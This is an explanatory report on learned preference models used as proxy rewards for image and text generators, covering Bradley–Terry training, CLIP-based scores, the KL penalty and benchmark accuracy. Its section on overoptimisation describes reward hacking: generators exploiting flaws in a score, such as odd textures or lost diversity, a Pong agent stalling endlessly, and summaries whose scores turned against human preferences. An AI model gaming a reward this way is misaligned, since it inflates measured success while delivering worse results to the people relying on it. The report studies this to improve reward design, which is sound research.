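# Learned preference models as proxy rewards: do higher scores mean people prefer the result?

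## What is a learned preference model, and why is it used as a reward?

A learned preference model is a neural network that gives each output of a generator, such as an image or a written answer, a single number meant to reflect how much people would like it. Researchers train it on human choices. They show someone two images made from the same prompt, note which one the person picks, and repeat this many thousands of times. Then they adjust the network so that its scores fit the choices as closely as possible. The trained model can score images that nobody has looked at. Developers use these scores to compare generators and to pick the best of several outputs. They also use them as a reward, a quantity that further training of the generator is meant to increase. A preference model used this way is called a reward model.

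### Why a model stands in for people

Training by reward needs far more judgments than people can supply. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a reward for each attempt and shifts towards whatever earned more. This can take thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to rate all of it would cost too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people compare short video clips of the system's behaviour, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and used that model to supply the reward.

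In one experiment, the system learned to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro. It played through 4 million frames, and the researchers made only about 1,300 comparisons. Contractors on the project's other tasks typically took three to five seconds per comparison. At four seconds each, 1,300 comparisons would take about an hour and a half, while judging every frame separately would take more than 4,400 hours. People also found it much easier to be consistent when choosing the better of two clips than when rating a clip on an absolute scale.

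Christiano and colleagues credited earlier work with the basic approach and described their own contribution as extending it to deep learning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) soon applied it to language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) followed with a larger project on summaries. Preference models for images followed in 2023, including ImageReward and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, both listed in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), and PickScore, released with *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). Training image generators also requires many judgments. In *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the generator draws 24 images for a single prompt, and all 24 need a score before it can learn from them.

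### How choices become scores

The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, each output has a hidden strength, and the choices people make are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative, gives

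P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. As the gap grows, the predicted disagreement approaches zero. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

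Training runs the formula in reverse. For each recorded choice the network scores the winner, w, and the loser, l, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log P(w preferred to l) = log(1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l)))

averaged over all the choices in the data. If the network scored the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scored the winner 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Each training step widens the gap in the winner's favour, and the strength of the push equals the probability that the network had given to the wrong outcome, 0.27 in the former case and 0.73 in the latter. Pairs that the network already orders correctly and by a wide margin therefore change it very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Ties fit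 in easily: Kirstain and colleagues gave each image in a tied pair a target probability of one half, which pulls the two scores together.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. If the prompt asks for a red bicycle, adding 5 points to every image's score doesn't change the predicted choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two scoring functions r and r′ as equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), where x is the prompt, y is the output and f is any function of the prompt alone. Equivalent functions predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

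A score of 22 for a picture of a bicycle and 20 for a picture of a castle is therefore no evidence that people like the bicycle picture more. Comparing two generators by their average scores over many prompts is safer, but the unknown shifts cancel only when both generators answer the same prompts. Researchers often fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, set it so that the human-written reference summaries in their data had an average score of 0.

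Comparisons also don't record the rater's reasons. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater prefers one answer to a medical question, but the choice doesn't show how much the rater valued caution and how much brevity. Several weightings of the two may fit the recorded choices equally well but score a new kind of answer differently.

### Embeddings, image generators and guidance

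A preference model for images has to relate a picture to a prompt. Neural networks represent both as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for text and one for images, trained to give matching texts and images similar embeddings. For example, the embedding of the words "a red bicycle" is close to the embeddings of pictures of red bicycles. Kirstain and colleagues trained a version of CLIP further on human choices to create PickScore, which scores an image by how well its embedding aligns with the prompt's.

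Diffusion models or closely related models generate the images. To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to pictures step by step and teach a network to reverse the process. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with a different seed. Flow matching, which Liu and colleagues called the dominant approach in 2025, trains the network to predict the direction from noise to image and usually needs fewer steps.

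At each step, most such generators make one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerate the difference. A setting called the guidance scale controls how much they exaggerate it. Higher values push the image harder towards the prompt and tend to saturate the image's colours.

The guidance scale used to generate images affects the data that preference models are trained on. Kirstain and colleagues collected choices through a web application in which people typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. When the paper was written, the application had collected 968,965 judgments from 6,394 users. When both images came from the same early version of the generator Stable Diffusion XL, users usually preferred a guidance scale of 9 to a scale of 3. Strongly guided images therefore win more often in the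 data, and a network trained on these choices can learn to favour their look whether or not it suits the prompt.

### The objective, and what the penalty is for

Once a preference model exists, optimisation changes the generator so that its outputs score higher. The general objective, whatever the algorithm, is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the expected score of the generator's outputs, p is the optimised generator's distribution over outputs, and p_base is that of the base model, the generator before optimisation. The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from p_base. It is the average of log(p(y|x) / p_base(y|x)) over the optimised generator's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It equals 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the optimised generator concentrates on outputs that the base model rarely produced.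 The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, which expresses the same trade-off.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write out. The best possible generator makes each output in proportion to

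p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 1, if one image scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is 2.7 times what it was under the base model. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Adding the same unknown constant to every score for a prompt leaves these ratios unchanged, so the lack of a fixed zero point doesn't affect optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where there is some reason to trust its scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the penalty was also used to keep text coherent and on topic in tasks where the model had to continue a text in a given style and people were asked to judge that style.

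In an experiment on images, the penalty protected against collapse. Liu and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise PickScore, which began at 21.72 on their test prompts. It reached 23.41 without the penalty and 23.31 with it, so the penalty barely lowered the score, although it made training take longer. Without the penalty, the outputs converged on one style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The evidence for this collapse is a set of sample images, not ratings from a panel of human judges.

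### Why predicting choices is not enough

Discussions of preference models often conflate three separate achievements: predicting people's choices between existing outputs, raising the score by optimisation, and producing outputs that people prefer. Researchers test prediction by holding back some recorded choices and counting how often the chosen output has the higher score. They can see a rise in score during training. To learn whether people prefer the optimised outputs, they have to show those outputs to people. Liu and colleagues checked the quality of their PickScore-trained images with other automatic scores and did not ask people, so their results show that PickScore rose but not whether people prefer the images.

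The score a generator optimises is a proxy reward. It stands in for a target, which here is the considered preference of the people the output is for. A gain in the proxy transfers when people also judge the output to be better.

Good prediction on test data does not guarantee that a preference model will work well as a reward. Accuracy is an average over the test outputs, while optimisation shifts outputs towards the highest scores, which belong both to excellent outputs and to ones the model overrates. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one image in a thousand from the base model has an odd texture, that the preference model overrates such images by 5 points, and that all images are equally good and otherwise score the same. The average error is then only 0.005 points, and a test on 500 pairs, the size of the Pick-a-Pic test set, would contain about one textured image. Under the exact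 solution above with β = 1, textured images rise from 0.1% of the output to 13%, at a divergence of half a nat. With β = 0.5, they make up 96% of the output, at 6.4 nats, and the average score rises by almost 5 points although the images are no better.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's expected error is small enough, the system optimised against it is sure to do well. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of training data that allow a reward model to meet that level and still produce a bad system. Similar problems persist under penalties like the KL term. The guarantee helps little in practice, because the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest case in the training data, and some possible images or texts are almost absent from that data. These are worst-case results,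 and Lukas Fluri notes in an online summary of the paper that deep learning often does better than the worst case. He leaves open how many real failures happen in the way the paper describes.

When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, so the volleys went on endlessly. The labels in that test came from the game's score, not from people. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue as the system's behaviour changes.

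Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar failure with human judges. They optimised text summarisers against one reward model to different degrees and paid labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences.

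Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the target falls. Reward hacking is one way to reach it. The generator raises its score through features that the score wrongly favours, such as odd textures, or through flaws that the score doesn't penalise. Usage varies. Aouad and colleagues treat the terms as near-synonyms, and Liu and colleagues count a loss of diversity as reward hacking. The distinction is useful because a generator can start reward hacking early, while its outputs are still improving overall.

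## What does a CLIP-based preference score add to the embedding beneath it?

CLIP can already score any image against any prompt by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This cosine, called the CLIP score, measures how well the image matches the prompt, but *Human Preference Score* (2023), which introduced the first HPS model, found that it is not sensitive to how attractive the image looks. PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's formula and retrain its encoders on human choices.

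### PickScore in full

Kirstain and colleagues score an image y for a prompt x as

s(x, y) = T · E_txt(x) · E_img(y)

E_txt(x) and E_img(y) are the two embeddings, scaled to length 1, so their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is the cosine. T is a number that CLIP learns along with its encoders. In PickScore it is about 98.9, according to *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators by reinforcement learning.

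A function called the softmax turns the scores of two images into the predicted probability that a person picks the first:

p̂₁ = exp(s(x, y₁)) / (exp(s(x, y₁)) + exp(s(x, y₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with s as the score. If T is 100 and the two cosines are 0.22 and 0.21, the scores are 22 and 21, and the predicted probability that the first image is preferred is 73%. Without T, the same cosines would give barely more than 50%. T matters because the cosines of CLIP-style models fall in a narrow positive band, as *ReCAST* notes. When Liu and colleagues optimised a generator for PickScore without a penalty, the average cosine rose only from about 0.220 to 0.237.

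The training loss is the KL divergence between the recorded choice p and the prediction p̂:

loss = p₁(log p₁ − log p̂₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log p̂₂)

Here p is [1, 0] if the user picked the first image, [0, 1] if they picked the second, and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. For a clear choice, the loss reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, a one-point gap between the two scores gives a loss of 0.12. Some prompts occur many times in the data, so Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appears.

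The training run started from CLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP, and took 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, which required less than an hour on eight GPUs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, peaked at 0.000003. The researchers measured accuracy on separate validation data every 100 steps and kept the best version. The run used at most 512,000 examples, less than one pass through the 583,747 in the training set, so it made small adjustments to an embedding that CLIP had already learned from a far larger collection of captioned images.

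Wu, Hao and colleagues used the same formula and nearly the same settings for HPSv2 (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023). They trained only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24.

### What the formula implies

Some properties of these scores can be deduced from the formula alone, whatever the training data. The score is s = T u·v, where u is the prompt's embedding and v is the image's, both of length 1.

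The image affects the score only through its embedding v, so two images with the same embedding get the same score under every prompt, however different they look to a person. Some detail is lost before encoding. HPSv2 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink a 1,024 by 1,024 picture until each remaining pixel stands for about 21 of the originals. The encoder then reduces the picture to 1,024 numbers. Flaws in fine texture may be lost in these steps, in which case the score can't reflect them.

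An embedding can capture some features of an image much better than others. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding could put images in order. With a small version of CLIP, the sum ordered photographs by aesthetic rating fairly well but could hardly order pictures of heads by their sideways tilt, with a rank correlation of 0.02 (1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation). Fine-tuning can restore such information. When the researchers trained seven encoders on tilt, the average correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.86. But preference training favors keeping a feature only if it helps predict the recorded choices.

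For a fixed prompt, the score is also linear in the image embedding v. The gap between two images is T u·(v₁ − v₂), so the prompt embedding u sets a direction, and the score measures how far along it an image lies. If every increase in colour saturation shifts v in roughly the same direction, the score for a given prompt either keeps rising with saturation or keeps falling. It can peak at a middle level only if the encoder maps increasing saturation onto a curved path. The score cannot exceed T, which it reaches when v equals u, but images with cosines near 0.22 score far below that.

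The score also splits into two parts. Let ū be the average embedding of many prompts, and write a particular prompt's embedding as u = ū + d. Then

s = T ū·v + T d·v

The term with ū is the same for every prompt, so it acts as a general quality score. The term with d averages to zero over the prompts, and it measures how much better the image suits this prompt than the average prompt. Because the two terms are added, a high value in one can make up for a low value in the other. If image A beats image B by 1.5 points on general quality and loses by 1 point on matching the prompt, the formula predicts that people choose A 62% of the time.

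The split is exact, but calling the terms "quality" and "matching" is an interpretation. The average depends on which prompts go into it, and the matching term can include kinds of quality that matter only for some prompts, such as visible brushwork in an oil painting.

### Four designs

The dot product is one of several ways to combine the prompt and the image. The simplest design leaves the prompt out. The LAION aesthetic predictor reads only the image's CLIP embedding, so a picture of a castle gets the same score whether the user asked for a castle or a bicycle. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey, describes the predictor's second version as five extra layers on top of a frozen CLIP, which stays unchanged while the new layers are trained. The predictor learns from ratings of single images, not from choices between two.

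PickScore and HPSv2 train both encoders on human choices, but they still combine the prompt and the image only in the final dot product. Scoring therefore takes little computation, because a developer can embed the prompt once and reuse the result for every candidate image.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on BLIP, another model of images and captions. It combines text and image features through cross-attention, which lets the representation of each word draw on features of the picture. A small network called a scoring head then turns the combined features into one number. For "a red cube on a blue sphere", such a model can in principle relate each phrase to the matching part of the picture before it produces a score.

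ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, quickly overfitted its 137,000 comparisons, so Xu and colleagues froze 70% of its layers. They also trained a version of CLIP with a scoring head as a baseline. The BLIP model correctly predicted 65.1% of the test choices and the CLIP model 63.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that part of this modest gap comes from how BLIP's training data were built, so the gap is weak evidence for cross-attention itself.

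The most recent design puts a scoring head on a large vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. HPSv3 uses a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that it learned from about a million human comparisons, while *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports 1.5 million. HPSv3's annotation guidelines explicitly covered both faithfulness to the prompt and how the image looks.

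*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a still larger model from Arena. The company runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images without knowing which generator made them. The model has 27 billion parameters and processes the prompt and image together, and a single linear layer turns its final internal state into a score. It was trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. During training, the researchers randomly varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise, so that the score would depend less on such surface properties.

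| Design | Examples | How the prompt enters | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on a frozen CLIP image embedding | LAION aesthetic predictor | Not at all | Ratings of single images |
| Two fine-tuned CLIP encoders | PickScore, HPSv2 | Dot product with the image embedding | About 584,000 and 645,000 training examples |
| BLIP with a scoring head | ImageReward | Cross-attention between text and image features | About 137,000 comparisons |
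| Large vision-language model with a scoring head | HPSv3, Arena's model | The model takes prompt and image together | A million or more comparisons; about 5 million votes |

A larger model avoids the limits of the dot product, but it still learns only from the information in the votes. Ban and colleagues write that their preference model doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt. Votes carry little information about whether every requested object is present, so the researchers add a separate reward that uses a checklist of questions about each prompt to measure this.

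All these models score each image separately. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) calls them pointwise. It contrasts them with pairwise models, which need a second image for comparison, and with generative reward models, which output text and so usually give only a yes or no or a coarse grade.

### What fine-tuning changes

Kirstain and colleagues examined pairs of images on which PickScore and the original CLIP-H disagreed. PickScore often favored the more attractive image, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt. The researchers based this on their reading of examples and did not measure how often it happened. *Arena-T2I Hard* also describes PickScore as tracking aesthetic appeal far more than fine details of the prompt. It attributes this partly to the data, since users gave only an overall verdict, and partly to CLIP's limited ability to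 represent how objects and their properties combine.

HPSv2 favours good-looking images partly because Wu and colleagues told their annotators to rank a clearly better-looking image above a badly distorted one, even if the distorted one fits the prompt better. In one of their examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns. Annotators should rank an image of a cat with elf-like ears instead of horns above the other image, because the other image has severe structural faults.

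The split into two terms suggests why preference training has this effect. CLIP was originally trained to match images with captions. When it picks a caption for an image, the general quality term is the same for every caption and cancels out. When it picks an image for a caption, a bonus for attractive images would raise the scores of wrong images as often as those of right ones. The original training therefore did little to encourage a general quality term. In preference training, both images come from the same prompt and may match it about equally well, so the choice can depend on general quality.

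An experiment in the *Supplementary* (2023) to *Pick-a-Pic* fits this explanation. The researchers tried in-batch negatives, a technique close to CLIP's original training. The chosen image now had to outscore its rival and also the images that other users had generated from other prompts in the same batch:

p̂ᵢ = exp(s(x, yᵢ)) / (sum of exp(s(x, y)) over all images y in the batch)

They expected the mixed objective to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little loss of accuracy. But it scored 65.2% on the Pick-a-Pic test set, against 70.5% for PickScore and 60.8% for the original CLIP-H, so it achieved less than half of PickScore's gain. This is likely because the extra images bring back the matching task, where favoring attractive images lowers accuracy. The experiment measured only agreement with users' choices, not whether the resulting score followed prompts more faithfully.

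### How much was already in the frozen embedding?

Few studies have directly tested whether frozen CLIP embeddings contain the information needed to predict people's choices between generated images. An early example is *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on the image generator DALL·E 2. Using 15,000 human comparisons from earlier evaluations, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the winner of each pair from the difference between the two images' frozen embeddings. This is a Bradley–Terry model with a linear score that ignores the prompt. They used it to narrow down settings before running human evaluations.

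The most informative comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained HPSv2 with all the layers of the image encoder frozen, so that the text encoder had to adapt instead. Accuracy on their test set was 78.4%, against 65.1% for the original CLIP and 83.3% for the full HPSv2. Nearly three-quarters of the gain therefore didn't require retraining those layers. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether they also froze the final projection, which turns the last layer's output into the embedding. If they didn't, less of the gain can be attributed to the original embedding.

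Much of that gain may come from general image quality. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, reached 76.8% on the same test. A text encoder can add a similar general term to the score by shifting all prompt embeddings in the same direction. The test images came from nine generators, some much weaker than others, which probably makes general quality unusually useful for predicting preferences. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the aesthetic predictor did no better than chance.

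There is more evidence about ratings of ordinary photographs. Sonthalia and colleagues found that a weighted sum of frozen embeddings predicted the order of aesthetic ratings in AVA, a large collection of rated photographs, with an average correlation of 0.65. Fine-tuning the encoders raised the average only to 0.69, while encoders with random weights gave 0.16. For the small CLIP model the correlation was 0.71, and about 16,000 of the 230,000 training photographs were enough to achieve most of that. Fine-tuning helped more on another collection, KonIQ-10k, where it raised the average from 0.76 to 0.90.

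*Beyond Labels* (2026) found a similar linear pattern in 21,979 landscape photographs. In *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022), pretrained CLIP's judgments of five abstract attributes matched people's about 80% of the time, but the test used only 15 pairs of images per attribute. So much of what people like in photographs lies along simple directions in the original embedding. But these studies used no prompts, and average ratings hide the disagreements that make individual choices hard to predict.

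*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) uses choices from Pick-a-Pic. It measures how well a linear map links prompt embeddings to image embeddings from separate vision models, and it reports that this alignment mirrors people's preferences. It compares all the preferred images as a group with all the rejected ones, so it doesn't establish how well the embeddings predict a single choice.

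Research on text is a reason for caution about such correlations. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) studied online debates in which people write opinions and vote on each other's. Participants approved of the statements closest to their own 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant ones. They then built harder cases, in which one statement kept a participant's wording but reversed the opinion, and another kept the opinion but changed the wording. Three widely used embedding models identified the statement that kept the opinion in only 6% to 27% of these cases.

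Most of the apparent preference signal had come from shared wording. When votes on a topic were available, a learned projection of the frozen embeddings onto a few directions worked much better than plain cosine similarity. So the embeddings contained the relevant information, but cosine similarity mixed it with everything else. Image embeddings may have the same problem if, for example, attractive pictures in the data tend to share a style.

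### Why richly detailed images can score lower

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that scores built on CLIP and BLIP undervalue richly detailed pictures. They took 800 short prompts, used language models to add details of style and atmosphere, and ran both versions through six image generators. For every generator, images from the expanded prompts averaged lower than images from the short prompts on CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, but higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor.

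Their explanation treats an image as a quantity of information. Part of it is shared with the text, and the rest is extra, such as texture and background. They propose that the CLIP score behaves roughly like

shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt carries 10 units of information. A plain image with 20 units, 9 of them shared with the prompt, scores 9/√(10 × 20), or 0.64. A detailed image with 40 units, including all 10 of the prompt's, scores 10/√(10 × 40), or 0.50. The detailed image scores lower even though it contains more of what the user asked for. Ba and colleagues offer this formula as an approximation and don't derive it from how CLIP's encoders work.

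PickScore's average fell only slightly in these data, by 0.02 to 0.29 points depending on the generator. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.29 means a 43% chance that people pick the detailed image, and a gap of 0.02 means nearly an even split. Measured as cosines, PickScore's drops were at most about a fifth of CLIP's. Training on human choices seems to have removed most, but not all, of the penalty for detail.

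The lower scores also may not have been wrong, because the comparison includes no human votes on these images. Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed versions were better, and they trained their model on the same assumption. They generated 360,000 images from expanded prompts and ranked each one above both images of a pair from Pick-a-Pic, without asking people which they preferred. Their combined model reproduces this assigned order perfectly. On the pairs that people had judged, it agrees with 66.4% of the choices, compared with 74.8% for PickScore. In 75% of cases, PickScore scored the assigned winner above the image that people had chosen.

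The proposed alternative has two parts. The ICT score (for "image-contained-text") measures how fully the image contains what the prompt describes. For images from Pick-a-Pic, its training target is based on the CLIP score divided by a threshold and capped at 1. For the detailed images, the target is always 1, so it doesn't penalize extra detail. The HP score (for "high preference") uses only the image and is trained to rank the detailed image first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

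The reward multiplies the two scores. In the dot product, general quality and matching add up, so a very attractive image can score well even if it leaves out part of the prompt. This is harder with a product, which falls towards zero when either factor does. The human evidence comes from a study of 300 prompts, in which ten annotators preferred images from a generator optimised against the combined score to images from one optimised against PickScore in 71% of comparisons.

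### Steering a score with words

Because the prompt sets the direction along which a CLIP-based score ranks images, changing the words changes what the score rewards. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, use this in a training method called SRPO. They add different control words to the same prompt, such as "Realistic photo" in one version and "CG Render" (a computer-graphics look) in the other. If C₁ is the text embedding with the wanted words and C₂ the one with the unwanted words, the reward for an image with embedding v is

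r = v·(C₁ − C₂)

Both text embeddings contain the average prompt embedding ū, so subtracting one cosine from the other cancels the general quality term exactly. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.24 with the "realistic" prompt and 0.22 with the "computer graphics" prompt. If glossy surfaces raise both cosines by 0.03, the difference is still 0.02, so adding gloss doesn't raise the generator's reward. Shen and colleagues want the method to neutralise general biases in the score while keeping the preference that the words express. A bias that affects one version of the prompt more than the other would remain.

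The subtraction also removes whatever was useful in the general term. Shen and colleagues describe a variant that can keep it:

r = v·((1 − k) C₂ + k C₁)

The two weights add up to 1, so the general term stays at its original strength while the effect of the control words grows with k. They compare this to the guidance scale, which also exaggerates the difference between two predictions.

The method worked with PickScore and HPSv2.1 (an updated HPSv2), and less well with the original CLIP. Human ratings of realism rose sharply. Control was strongest for adjectives that are common in the score's training prompts or that the underlying model recognises easily. "Painting", the most frequent word, gave the best results, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" led to grid-like artefacts and little overall improvement. Combining a rare style with a common one helped, as with "Renaissance-style" and "oil painting".

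When an aesthetic predictor takes no prompt, there are no words to change, so Shen and colleagues instead compared each image's score with that of a slightly noisy copy. They found that this also reduced reward hacking, even though the predictor's scores for noisy images may not be accurate.

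## How well do preference models predict human choices?

### The results of 2023

When Kirstain and colleagues released PickScore, it predicted people's choices better than any other public score. It scored 70.5% on the Pick-a-Pic test set, against 66.7% for the first HPS, 61.1% for ImageReward, 60.8% for the original CLIP-H and 56.8% for the LAION aesthetic predictor, which did no better than random guessing. Human annotators scored 68.0% on the same task, so Kirstain and colleagues described PickScore's performance as "superhuman".

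Chance is above 50% because users could declare a tie. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label, half a point if only one of them is a tie, and nothing otherwise. A score predicts a tie when the two images' predicted probabilities differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each score on separate validation data. Calling every pair a tie therefore earns a full point on the real ties and half a point on the rest. If 68 of the 500 test pairs were ties, this strategy would score (68 + 432/2) / 500, or 56.8%. The aesthetic predictor also scored 56.8%, which suggests that its tuned threshold made every pair a tie.

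The "superhuman" result is weaker than it sounds because, as Kirstain and colleagues point out, PickScore beat people who did not know what the prompt writer intended. The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they saw only the prompt and the two images. A user who typed "a castle at night" may have wanted a ruin and picked the image that showed one, but an annotator had no way to know that. PickScore also led by only 2.5 points, and with 500 pairs, sampling error alone is about two points on each figure.

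Later models have hardly improved on the 2023 result. *HPSv3++* (2026) lists 72.2% for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic and 70.5% for its successor, also called HPSv3++. Models may not be able to predict these choices much better, since each choice records one person's verdict and depends partly on intentions that the prompt leaves out.

Mistakes on single pairs matter less when researchers only want to rank generators. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on 60% of prompts, and a score matches their choices 70% of the time, with random errors. A would then win 54% of comparisons by score (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), which is usually enough to identify the better generator over a thousand prompts.

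Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore on images from three models, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. Annotators ranked the nine resulting images for each of 100 captions of everyday photographs. The nine settings' win rates according to PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with their win rates according to the annotators. For the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), then the standard measure, the correlation was −0.900. FID uses an image-recognition network to turn a set of generated images and a set of real ones into embeddings, then measures how far apart the two sets are in the mean and covariance of their embeddings. It does not use the prompts.

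Ignoring prompts could make a measure uninformative, but it doesn't explain why the measure would be wrong almost every time. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that the guidance scale is the cause, because higher values give vivid pictures that people like but that look less like ordinary photographs. If so, guidance may also have inflated PickScore's result, since a score could do well on these nine settings largely by favouring strong guidance. Their broader test used 14,000 choices by real users across 45 generator settings, and the correlation was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP-H.

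### A harder test with newer generators

These figures don't hold for images from newer generators. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in December 2025, includes 1,000 pairs of images from more recent generators, such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Chance is 50%, and the CLIP score reached 51.0%, ImageReward 54.0%, HPSv2 54.7%, PickScore 58.6% and HPSv3 60.2%. General-purpose models did better when simply asked to compare the two images. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, scored 64.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%.

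The pairs are hard because Hu and colleagues filtered them twice. First, nine general-purpose models judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded any pair on which at least 17 of the 18 verdicts agreed (a 90% threshold). Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators' ratings were far apart, showed no clear preference on average, or split into a tie. About half of the annotated pairs survived, and agreement among annotators on those pairs is 95.3%.

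The remaining pairs are clear to people but difficult for models, so noisy labels can't explain a low score here, though they might on Pick-a-Pic. But the test understates how well a model would do on an ordinary mix of pairs, which includes many easy ones. It may also be unfair to the models used in the filtering, such as GPT-5, because it leaves out pairs that nearly all of them probably got right. Hu and colleagues think the variety of judges and the high threshold keep this bias small. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B were not among the nine judges.

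Preference training still helped. PickScore beat the CLIP score by 7.6 points, and HPSv3 beat a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size by almost ten. Newer preference models have closed most of the remaining gap. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that writes weighted criteria for the prompt, then scores both images on each criterion. The model reached 72.0%. Its training examples started from human preferences, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the criteria and scores in them. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a critique before scoring.

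Kan and colleagues also ran the models on GenAI-Bench, a collection of human comparisons from 2024. Some of its pairs had mismatched images or wrong labels, so three experts judged the pairs again. The researchers kept only the pairs on which all three experts agreed with the original label. The table shows accuracy in percent on both tests.

| Model | Type | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench, checked pairs |
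|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Preference model | 55.0 | 78.1 |
| PickScore | Preference model | 57.6 | 79.2 |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2 | 81.0 |
| RubricRM (9 billion parameters) | Preference-trained, compares pairs | 72.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General-purpose | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 74.4 | 84.8 |

GPT-5.4 leads PickScore by 10 points on the newer test but trails it by 5 on the older one, GenAI-Bench, whose images date from 2024 or earlier. We would expect this reversal if PickScore works best on images like those it learned from. But the two tests also differ in their prompts and in how researchers selected the pairs, so the age of the images may not explain the reversal.

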